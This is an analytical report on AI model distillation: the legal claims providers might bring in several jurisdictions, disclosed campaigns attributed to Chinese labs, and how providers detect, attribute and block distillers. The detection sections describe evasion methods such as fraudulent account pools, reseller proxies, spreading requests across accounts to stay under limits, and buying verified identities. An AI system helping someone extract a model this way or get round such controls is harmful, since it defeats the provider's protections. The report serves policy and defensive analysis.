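A provider would cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) in response. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on CD and put the listings online for a fee, although the license allowed only non-commercial use. Copyright did not protect the listings, but a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the license, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Courts elsewhere in the country have been less willing to accept this reasoning, and because every customer must accept a provider's standard terms, those terms look more like a rule for everyone than a negotiated agreement does.

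Variant, an investment firm that wants distillation to remain available as a counterweight to the largest labs, concludes that a ban on training is vulnerable to preemption. Rules on access, such as those against giving false account details or evading blocks, are much safer because they concern conduct. This seems right, so the provider should state the two kinds of rule separately and keep records of its losses from violations of the access rules, such as staff time spent on investigations. X's case failed partly because it couldn't point to such losses.

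### Copyright and trade secrets

A provider suing for copyright infringement has to prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression. A distiller copies outputs, but US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and a model's answers normally don't have one. If a customer's own contribution were creative enough for copyright, the customer would own that copyright under the provider's terms. Variant considers two other arguments, that the outputs are adaptations of the weights or of the training data. Both look weak, because the weights have the same authorship problem and most of the training data belongs to other people.

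Even if a provider could establish a copyright, it would still face a fair use defense. It could cite *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a court rejected that defense from a start-up that had copied a legal publisher's summaries to train a competing research tool. But AI companies rely on fair use when authors sue them, so a provider that won with this argument would weaken its own defense in those cases.

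Trade secret law forbids using improper means to acquire information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A frontier model's weights easily qualify as such information, but a distiller never obtains them. Federal law also treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret. A company may buy a competitor's product and take it apart, and sending questions to a public API seems similar.

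The best precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* applies to distillation. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days from a public insurance website. The appeals court held that although no single quote was secret, it might be improper to take more of them than any human could. Distillation differs in two ways. The insurance site was meant for people, whereas an API is built for software to send requests in bulk. The quotes also came from an existing database that the owner was protecting, while the model generates most of a distiller's answers only when asked.

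The provider's case would be stronger if the distiller had found a way to get hidden reasoning traces, because the provider does try to keep those secret, or had lied to get access, since the statute lists misrepresentation among improper means. No court has ruled on either situation. Trade secret law applies more clearly when someone leaves with the secret itself. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) covers a suit in which xAI alleged that a former researcher did this.

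### Computer fraud and false accounts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, applies to people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license-plate database for money had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database and only his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who trains a rival model on another model's answers probably hasn't committed computer fraud, even if the provider's terms forbid it.

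In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the act either, since anyone could view them without a password. An AI provider is in a stronger position than LinkedIn was because its API requires an account. According to Variant, courts have also accepted that someone who returns through fake accounts after the owner has revoked their access lacks authorization. A provider that wants to use this law should therefore clearly notify the lab that its access has been revoked. The provider must also show a loss of at least $5,000. Some judges count only harm to the computer systems, while others include the cost of investigating the intrusion and strengthening defenses. LinkedIn had more success with its contract claim, as a court found that hiQ had breached the user agreement and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

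Lying to open an account can also be fraud under state law. The provider has to prove that someone knowingly made a false statement to get access, that it reasonably relied on the statement, and that it suffered harm. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A false name is easier to prove than what happened inside a training run, and a claim about lies is less likely to be preempted than one about copying. Harm is harder to show if the account holders paid the normal price for their queries, because the provider then has to explain how the lie harmed it.

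### Lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no provider is publicly known to have sued over distillation, so no court has tested these arguments in a distillation case. A private arbitration could have happened without the public knowing. Anthropic announced no suit when it accused the three labs in February 2026. After it accused Alibaba in June, it asked Congress for export controls (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

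Distance can't fully explain the lack of lawsuits. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. xAI is American, so OpenAI could easily serve papers on it, yet no suit over this has come to light. Beck Reed Riden points to a defense that a company in xAI's position could raise, which is that it queried the other company's models to validate its own. Musk described this as standard practice, and a large set of test queries can look the same as a large set of training queries. The plaintiff would have to prove that the answers were used for training. It would probably also have to hand over documents about its own training data, which few AI companies would want to do.

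A dispute over licensed data is the closest thing to a test of such terms. In November 2025 the legal database company Fastcase sued Alexi, alleging that Alexi had used its data to train a competing AI product. According to the law firm Proskauer, Alexi asked in December for emergency relief to preserve its access during the case, and argued that its agreement with Fastcase allowed this use of the data. Fastcase had a direct agreement with Alexi, so its position is simpler than that of a provider whose outputs passed through several parties.

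### The European Union and China

European law is more favorable than US law to a contractual ban on distillation, but not much more favorable to a provider's other claims. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, notes that providers usually transfer any rights in outputs to the user, and doubts that something thousands of users can get is secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive generally permits reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product unless a contract restricts it, so a ban in the terms may matter more there than in the US. The EU's highest court also held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) that the owner of a database with no copyright or special database right may still limit its use by contract. That case didn't concern AI, but it suggests that a European distiller would have no close equivalent of the American preemption defense. Anthropic's European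 customers agree to Irish law and arbitration in Dublin.

China's government rejects the accusations. In September 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, accused the US of a double standard, and said the US claims had no legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). However, since October 2025 China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has prohibited companies from using fraud, or getting around technical controls, to obtain data that another company lawfully holds, where this harms that company and disrupts competition. Using thousands of fake accounts could fit that description, but an American provider that refuses to sell in China would still have to persuade a Chinese court that it suffered harm in that market.

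### A lab that buys access from a reseller

Suppose a company in Singapore opens 500 Claude accounts under false names and sells access to a lab in Shanghai. The lab collects two million answers, trains a student model on them and publishes its weights under the MIT license. A software company in Ohio then downloads the model and builds a product on it.

Only the reseller agreed to Anthropic's terms. It broke the bans on resale and on helping others train a competing model, and it lied about who it was. Anthropic can seek damages through arbitration in San Francisco and ask a California court to order the reseller to stop. Singapore has agreed by treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards. However, a small reseller may have few assets and can close one company and open another.

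The terms don't bind the lab because it never accepted them. Anthropic could argue that the reseller was acting as the lab's agent, or that the lab deliberately induced the reseller to break its contract. For the second argument, Anthropic would need to show that the lab knew about the terms, which shouldn't be difficult when they are public and the lab is in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. It would also need to connect the lab to the accounts. A California court might accept jurisdiction over a foreign company that deliberately targeted a California business, and could give judgment even if the lab didn't appear. Chinese courts rarely enforce American court judgments, so Anthropic would have to look for the lab's assets elsewhere. A lab that opened the accounts itself would be easier to pursue, at least on paper, because it would have accepted the arbitration clause, and China has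 signed the same treaty as Singapore.

Anthropic could bring the Ohio company before an American court, but it has very little to sue the company for. The company accepted a license from the lab but never agreed to any terms with Anthropic. It didn't copy any text whose copyright Anthropic owns, log in to Anthropic's systems, or lie to anyone. Anthropic can't easily have the model taken down either, because the usual legal notice to a hosting site requires the sender to assert a copyright.

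The remaining possibility is trade secret law, which can apply to people who "knew or had reason to know" that a secret was stolen. An Ohio company that downloads the model after US agencies have publicly accused the lab would find it harder to claim ignorance. But a court would have to accept that the student's weights contain one of Anthropic's secrets, and that the secret is still secret once anyone can download the weights. Beck Reed Riden considers the legal position of such users unsettled and advises companies to check where their models came from.

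In most cases, it wouldn't matter if the Ohio company were also a customer of the provider. Anthropic's restriction concerns access to its own service, not downloading somebody else's model. Under OpenAI's agreement, answers generated for other users don't count as the customer's output, so the ban on training with output doesn't cover them. People who downloaded the ChatGPT conversations on ShareGPT in 2023 benefited from the same gap, provided they had not generated the conversations themselves.

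Providers can narrow the gap by selling only to businesses under negotiated contracts and requiring those businesses to impose the restrictions on their own customers. Variant expects American labs to move in that direction. The drawback is that small developers and researchers would no longer be able to sign up with a credit card. Once the distilling lab has published the student model, the provider's contracts with its customers cannot control who uses it.

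### The charge of double standards

Henderson and Lemley complain that AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without asking, and now object when others train on their models' outputs. Lichtenberg reports that online commentators reacted the same way when Anthropic accused the three Chinese labs. Jenkins points out that Anthropic's warning about rivals acquiring capabilities at a fraction of the cost closely resembles what authors say about Anthropic.

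Providers can answer, much as the US security agencies do, that they object to how the labs got access. Fair use is a defense to copyright claims, but it doesn't give anyone the right to break a contract or open accounts under false names. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled that training on books was fair use, but Anthropic still paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had obtained books from pirate libraries.

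That answer works against a lab with thousands of fake accounts. It is less convincing as a defense of the training ban itself, because many websites whose text went into AI models also had terms that forbade scraping. Reddit sued Anthropic for breaking such terms, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's contract claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 the federal court disagreed and sent the case back to state court, as Variant recounts. If Anthropic ever sues a distiller for breach of its own terms, the distiller will quote that argument against it. A judge is likely to notice the inconsistency, although the law doesn't prevent a company from changing its position between cases.

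At most, the charge shows that providers should accept for others the rules they want for themselves. It doesn't show that those rules should permit everything. An author who objects to AI training has no reason to be pleased when a second company trains on the first one's outputs.

### The competition-law objection

A company may usually refuse to deal with a rival. If it instead sells to everyone on condition that no buyer uses the product to compete, that condition is part of an agreement, and antitrust law treats agreements more strictly than refusals. Henderson and Lemley therefore expect bans on competing models to fare worse in court than bans on harmful uses such as disinformation. They list antitrust, misuse of intellectual property and other public policy doctrines as grounds on which a court might refuse to enforce a ban on competing models.

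OpenAI and Anthropic face another difficulty because they chose California law for their contracts, and a California statute voids agreements that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business. However, the California Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that restraints between businesses are void only if they do more harm than good to competition. A distiller who invoked the statute would have to prove that harm, which Variant concedes may not be easy when the lab is one of many.

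The provider would reply that it pays for research that others could copy cheaply, and that it would invest less, or sell less openly, if it couldn't stop them. It could add that rivals still have plenty of other teachers, since a developer barred from training on Claude can train on R1, which DeepSeek permits. This second argument is fairly strong while open-weight models stay close to the frontier. It would weaken if they fell far behind and every leading provider kept the same ban, because a new developer would then have no comparable teacher.

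The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's wording than to OpenAI's. A ban on training competing models has at least some connection with copying, but a ban on using Claude to build any competing product also covers software that reproduces none of Claude's abilities. Jenkins raises a related concern about Anthropic's decision in early 2026 to stop outside coding tools from using its cheaper subscriptions, which pushed developers toward Anthropic's own tool or its more expensive API. She suggests such restrictions deserve scrutiny under European competition rules if the provider has significant market power.

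Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave the decision to each company's terms. They accept that if courts refuse to enforce the terms, developers lose one of their few tools against harmful misuse of their models, as well as against competition.

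## Detecting distillation in a provider's traffic

Lawsuits offer providers little, so their main defense is to detect distillation while it is happening and cut off access. A provider can see each prompt, the account that sent it, and how that account connects and pays, but not what the customer does with the answers. Investigators therefore have to infer from behavior whether the customer is training a model on them. Innocent customers can look guilty at every step, as investigators flag suspicious prompts, link the accounts behind them, attribute those accounts to an organization, act against it, and pass what they learned to other companies.

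### The disclosed campaigns

Three American companies described campaigns against their models in February 2026. OpenAI reported in a memo that Chinese actors had systematically targeted its models to try to recreate the whole training process, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, Lawfare reports. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

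In April, White House official Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation against foreign entities, mainly in China. He also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out the largest known campaign. It involved 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Anthropic's letter, as reported in Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026).

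Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese labs and much larger numbers. All the counts in this table are Anthropic's own:

| Lab | Disclosed | Period of activity | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not given | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | not given | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | not given | over 13 million |
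| Alibaba | June | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The September report also accuses SenseTime and, again, MiniMax, without giving a number of exchanges for either.

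The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The larger one averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day, which is consistent with Anthropic's reported peak of nearly 3 million. It is harder to reconcile with the June figure, which averages only 640,000 a day. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after June 5, more than three times the earlier daily rate. Either the campaign grew sharply after Anthropic discovered it, or Anthropic had missed a large part of it in June.

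On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies' list includes StepFun, which does not appear in Anthropic's disclosures, but omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic accuses.

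The public response has come mainly from China's government, which promised countermeasures if the US uses the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. Chen and Li write in the state-run Global Times that the agencies provided no evidence. Of the accused companies, DeepSeek has come closest to a specific answer, but its statement about OpenAI's text in its pre-training data doesn't address the Claude accounts.

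### Flagging suspicious prompts

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen repeatedly, in which the user tells the model that it is an expert data analyst who should deliver insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any office worker might send this prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations aimed at the same narrow skill arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

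Repetition and narrow focus are the basic signals. Investigators also look for requests whose answers are most useful for training a model, such as asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer or to grade answers against a rubric. Wildeford and Bearman also list requests for ranked pairs of answers, which developers use in reinforcement learning, and large jobs that clean up datasets. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns. Some campaigns are fairly easy to detect. Anthropic says, for example, that Alibaba's software inserted the same instruction into every request.

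Plenty of legitimate work produces similar traffic. An insurer that uses Claude to read 50,000 claims sends the same instructions 50,000 times on one narrow subject, and may ask for the reasoning so that an employee can check it. Researchers who evaluate a model also send one template with thousands of different questions, and often use a model to grade answers against a rubric. A benchmark of 10,000 questions with 15 attempts at each would produce 150,000 exchanges, as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. DeepSeek's requests to reconstruct the reasoning behind completed answers are harder to explain innocently, since an evaluation would seldom need this. An academic studying reasoning might need it, though, and providers have largely tolerated academic distillation.

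The source of the questions can help a provider tell these users apart. An insurer's prompts contain claims from its own business. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, many of them public, and its traffic usually stops when the evaluation ends. A distiller tends to need a continuous supply of new and varied tasks.

Screening prompts is least effective when real users wrote them. In its September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models', and collected exchanges for training. Xiaomi allegedly saved its customers' sessions and replayed them through Claude. The text of such a request may be identical to what a programmer would send Claude directly. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, which can give a lab Claude's answers without it sending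 Anthropic any prompts.

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms, because distillers are rare among a provider's customers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to distillers. The detector finds 90% of those and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one legitimate account in a thousand. It then flags 22,500 distillers' accounts and 9,975 innocent ones:

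$$\text{innocent share of flagged accounts} = \frac{0.001 \times 9{,}975{,}000}{0.001 \times 9{,}975{,}000 + 0.9 \times 25{,}000} \approx 31\%$$

The result is very sensitive to the inputs, as these other illustrative cases show:

| Distillers' accounts among 10 million | False positive rate | Distillers' accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.1% | 22,500 | 9,975 | 31% |
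| 25,000 | 1% | 22,500 | 99,750 | 82% |
| 273 | 0.1% | 246 | 10,000 | 98% |

The last row uses the number of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic says Zhipu rotated through over ten days. A provider that banned every account the detector flagged would cut off about 40 innocent customers for each Zhipu account it caught. Investigators can use flags to choose which accounts to examine, but a flag is poor grounds for a ban.

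### Linking accounts

Distillers spread their requests over many accounts, so a single account may look ordinary. The June figures for Alibaba come to 1,152 exchanges per account over 45 days:

$$\frac{28{,}800{,}000}{25{,}000 \times 45} \approx 26 \text{ exchanges per account per day}$$

A programmer using a coding agent can exceed that average in an hour, because each step the agent takes can be a separate request. A daily limit low enough to stop these accounts would make the service useless to many paying customers. Some accounts were probably more active than others, but with an average this low, most could have stayed far below any reasonable limit.

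Anthropic's September report allows the same calculation for several other cases. The results are rough, since most of the counts are approximate:

| Case | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Zhipu, processing of reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
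| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | about 850 |

Limits on single accounts might have caught Alibaba's campaign at its peak, and perhaps Zhipu's, but not Moonshot's or Xiaomi's. They would also miss a small campaign. The s1 project needed only 1,000 examples, and one account sending 26 requests a day could collect that many answers in under six weeks. The disclosed campaigns are therefore a biased sample, because they were large or careless enough for Anthropic to find.

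Investigators link accounts by looking for features that separate customers wouldn't normally have in common. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It thought the lab was distributing requests so that no account became too busy. The agencies' joint advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with far more usage than their price would suggest, which several developers may be sharing.

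Each of these also has innocent explanations. A company may pay for 300 employees' accounts with one credit card. Scheduled jobs at unrelated businesses often start exactly on the hour, a class of students may start an assignment at the same time, and a company that switches from a competing provider may need its full allowance on the first day. A shared internet address is weak evidence because many unrelated people can use the same one. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, estimates how widely an address is shared by counting the connection ports and different browsers it sees there.

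Reseller proxies, or "transfer stations", are a particular problem because they hide the real user behind their own accounts. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that the security firm Team Cymru found more than 10,000 such servers masking activity from China. But companies ordinarily use the same type of server to store repeated queries and reduce costs, so finding a proxy between the user and the model doesn't establish that anyone is hiding.

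Combining signals helps a great deal if they are independent. In the same example, suppose that half of the 22,500 flagged distillers' accounts share a payment card with another flagged account, and that only 1% of the 9,975 innocent ones do. Requiring both signals leaves 11,250 distillers' accounts and about 100 innocent ones. The innocent share falls from 31% to less than 1%, but half of the distillers' accounts are no longer flagged.

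In practice the signals won't be fully independent. Many of the innocent accounts that a detector flags are likely to belong to large businesses, which tend to pay for many accounts with one card. If 20% of the innocent accounts share a card, they make up 15% of the accounts that remain. An investigator should therefore prefer links that a large business would not produce, such as 50 supposedly unrelated customers in different countries who use the same card and change their prompts in the same minute.

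### Attributing the group to an organization

A linked group of accounts may belong to a lab, to a proxy with thousands of customers, or to both. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" through internet addresses, metadata (technical details attached to each request), infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

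These methods are good, but they mostly establish who was using Claude. An employee of an AI lab might also use it to compare products or write ordinary software, as the agencies say MiniMax did. Such use would still break Anthropic's rules, since it doesn't sell access in China, but it wouldn't be distillation.

Anthropic goes further in some cases, saying for example that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning traces into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A provider wouldn't normally know this from its own traffic. But if the labs also used Claude to build their training systems, their prompts could have revealed what the systems were for. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor training runs.

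Forwarded requests can mislead an investigator about who sent them. Anthropic found a request to analyze surveillance footage from Chengdu and thinks the request came from someone affiliated with the Chinese military. By its account, that person sent the request to Kimi, Moonshot's model, and Moonshot passed it to Claude. An investigator who judged by the content alone would have blamed the wrong organization. Proxies cause the same problem, because some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

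Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic has published counts and descriptions but not the logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these labs and supports tighter export controls. Even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions on the labs, accepts that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted companies.

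The joint advisory could have provided independent confirmation, but some of the teacher models it lists seem too recent. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek distilled 12 named models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Three of them appear to have come out after that period, namely GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (end of September 2025). Grok 4, released in July, is borderline. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1 itself, which was released in January 2025.

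The agencies may also have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, since the company kept updating V3 until late 2025. In that case, the period they gave is wrong, but their claim about distillation may be right.

*Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) counts 18 entries in Moonshot's list. One is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a permissive license. Moonshot could have downloaded it and trained on its outputs without opening an account or deceiving anyone, so its inclusion in a list of malicious extraction needs further explanation. The entry also suggests that the agencies had sources other than OpenAI's traffic, since OpenAI can't see what people do with a downloaded model. The list includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and would be a strange choice of teacher in 2025. It also has separate entries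 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are the same model.

The agencies also allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't settle this. It mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model but doesn't name the lab there. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is Zhipu's, which it says Zhipu abandoned. Most of its allegations about Moonshot concern Opus.

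The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek had already said in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

These mistakes don't clear the companies, because Anthropic's report of the fraudulent accounts doesn't depend on the agencies' lists, and intelligence agencies often have evidence they can't publish. But the mistakes are a reason to treat the advisory as an accusation by a well-informed party, and to ask for the underlying records before penalizing a particular company.

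### Acting against the accounts

A provider that is confident of its findings can block the requests and ban the accounts. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because proxy networks replace them with new ones. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organization before acting against all of its accounts together.

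Waiting to ban the accounts lets investigators learn more from a live campaign, as they did when MiniMax switched to the new model, and avoids revealing to the distiller which accounts the provider has noticed. But at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, one more week of observation could give the lab 20 million more answers. The provider could also alter its answers to make them less useful for training, as the agencies recommend.

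Identity checks are less drastic than immediate bans. Anthropic can require users to verify who they are when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This is sensible when 31% of the detector's flags fall on innocent users, because a legitimate customer loses a few minutes and keeps the account. Wildeford and Bearman would require some verification from all API customers, particularly those with high volumes, but the averages above suggest that a volume threshold would miss many of the accounts used for distillation.

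Identity checks will not stop a determined proxy. Uren describes a market in which intermediaries provide false documents or pay real people in poorer countries to complete the verification. The market doesn't depend on AI labs for its income, because its customers include students, professors, software developers and hobbyists in China, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some proxies can charge so little partly because they also sell logs of their customers' conversations to model developers. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax went further and set up a proxy through a shell company that offered only American models, probably to collect training data.

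Closing a proxy would therefore cut off many people who aren't distilling anything and may not know that anyone is recording them. They are breaking Anthropic's regional rules, but a ban aimed at a lab is harsh on a student. Some proxies also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Disabling those companies' accounts would punish the victims of the theft, so it would be better to replace the keys and warn the customers.

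The burden also falls unevenly within the provider's permitted markets. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. Delays hurt researchers and small companies most, and their work is among the most likely to resemble distillation. A provider that wants to keep these customers should explain suspensions, have a person review appeals quickly, and let researchers register projects in advance, though its contracts generally don't require any of this.

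Investigators' need for data conflicts with customers' privacy. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts, and Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements as one way state-linked users have evaded its controls. Keeping more data would make detection easier, but it would expose the confidential work of customers who have done nothing wrong.

### Pooling evidence across companies

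A careful distiller uses several providers, so each one sees only part of the campaign. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu had another American company's model solve security exercises and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Each company could see only its own part of this work and might have mistaken it for an ordinary evaluation.

Account fraud can be spread across providers in the same way. If four providers each investigate when ten accounts share a payment card, a proxy can use the same card for six accounts at each provider without triggering an investigation, even though the card pays for 24 accounts in total. Cloud companies and aggregators, which offer many models through one connection, hold other evidence. An aggregator may know who is paying but not recognize the pattern in the prompts, while the model's provider sees the prompts but often receives no information about the user.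 The agencies therefore recommend combining evidence from model providers, cloud companies and aggregators.

Sharing indicators also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels a university's internet address as a distiller's, the university's researchers could lose access to every major model in the same week. Providers also define abuse differently, so a flag that means "resold access" at one may mean "probable distillation" at another. Each shared indicator should come with the type of abuse, the evidence, a level of confidence and an expiry date. The recipient should look for evidence in its own traffic before banning anyone.

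OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started sharing information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Amazon and Meta are also members. But SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, is not, and neither are any start-ups, according to another Just Security article. Grok is one of the four model families that the agencies say Chinese companies targeted, so evidence about the campaigns against Grok may not reach the Forum.

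### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* concludes that companies could probably defend narrow sharing about distillation under this rule, such as sharing the signatures of fraudulent account networks or new techniques that distillers use. But each case needs its own analysis, and cautious company lawyers limit what employees may share. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust was limiting the exchange of information. A company can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department for an opinion, but the answer often takes months, and a distillation campaign may be over by then.

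The two agencies dealt with a similar problem in 2014, when companies were reluctant to share information about hacking. The agencies wrote in a joint policy statement that they did not believe antitrust "is — or should be — a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing." They reasoned that technical information about threats is very different from information about prices or business plans. The statement helps AI companies by analogy, but it doesn't mention distillation, bind courts, or prevent a private company from suing.

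Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators of a cybersecurity threat for cybersecurity purposes. They must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The act doesn't permit them to exchange customer lists or prices, or to organize a boycott.

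It isn't clear how much distillation the act covers. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat requires an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information, and excludes actions that solely violate a consumer's terms of service. Using stolen API keys fits the definition well, and opening fake accounts to return after a ban may fit it. A paying business customer's violation of a ban on training probably doesn't, because asking a model questions doesn't harm the system. So the companies have a stronger legal basis for sharing evidence of fraudulent access than for sharing suspicions about how someone used the answers.

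The act has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and a stopgap keeps its protections in force only until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A long-term renewal is stuck in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). If the act lapses again, sharing won't automatically become illegal, but companies will have to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement.

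Several proposals would give companies more legal certainty about sharing information. The Law Reform Institute, one of whose members wrote *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, has asked the Justice Department and FTC for a statement like the one from 2014, covering distillation and other AI security risks. Just Security suggests that Congress then add a safe harbor, a legal exemption for sharing information about listed risks, either when it renews the 2015 act or in the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. That bill, which a House committee approved in April 2026, would already let companies share information with the government voluntarily and confidentially, but it would not by itself protect companies that share directly with one another. The White House promised in April to help private companies coordinate, but that promise would not protect them in court either.

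A safe harbor should have clear limits, because the companies sharing information compete with some of the customers they would discuss. Suppose OpenAI suspects an American start-up of distillation and sends its name to Anthropic and Google, and all three agree to stop serving it. The start-up would lose access to three leading providers because a competitor suspected it, perhaps after mistaking a benchmark test for distillation. A court could see this as a boycott. The companies can reduce the risk by sharing only technical indicators, not prices or product plans, and by deciding separately whom to suspend. A legislature could add independent audits and a right to correct false reports, which would also help wrongly flagged customers regain access.

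## Limiting what a model's answers give away

Detection misses some distillers and catches others only after they have collected many answers, so a provider can also limit how much anyone could learn from an answer. The measures range from checking who customers are to not selling a model at all, and all of them burden honest customers in some way.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

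### Verifying customers

Customer verification is the mildest measure. The provider asks for an identity document or business registration, compares it with the payment details, and can reserve its strongest models for customers who pass. OpenAI has done this since April 2025 for some advanced models in its API. People who don't have an accepted document, or won't send one to an AI company, lose access.

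Verification establishes who opened an account, which helps little when intermediaries sell identities that pass the checks. A provider could test whether the checks work by comparing how often verified and unverified accounts appear in the distillation networks it uncovers. A persistently low gray-market price for verified accounts would also indicate that the checks aren't much of an obstacle.

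### Hiding and summarizing reasoning traces

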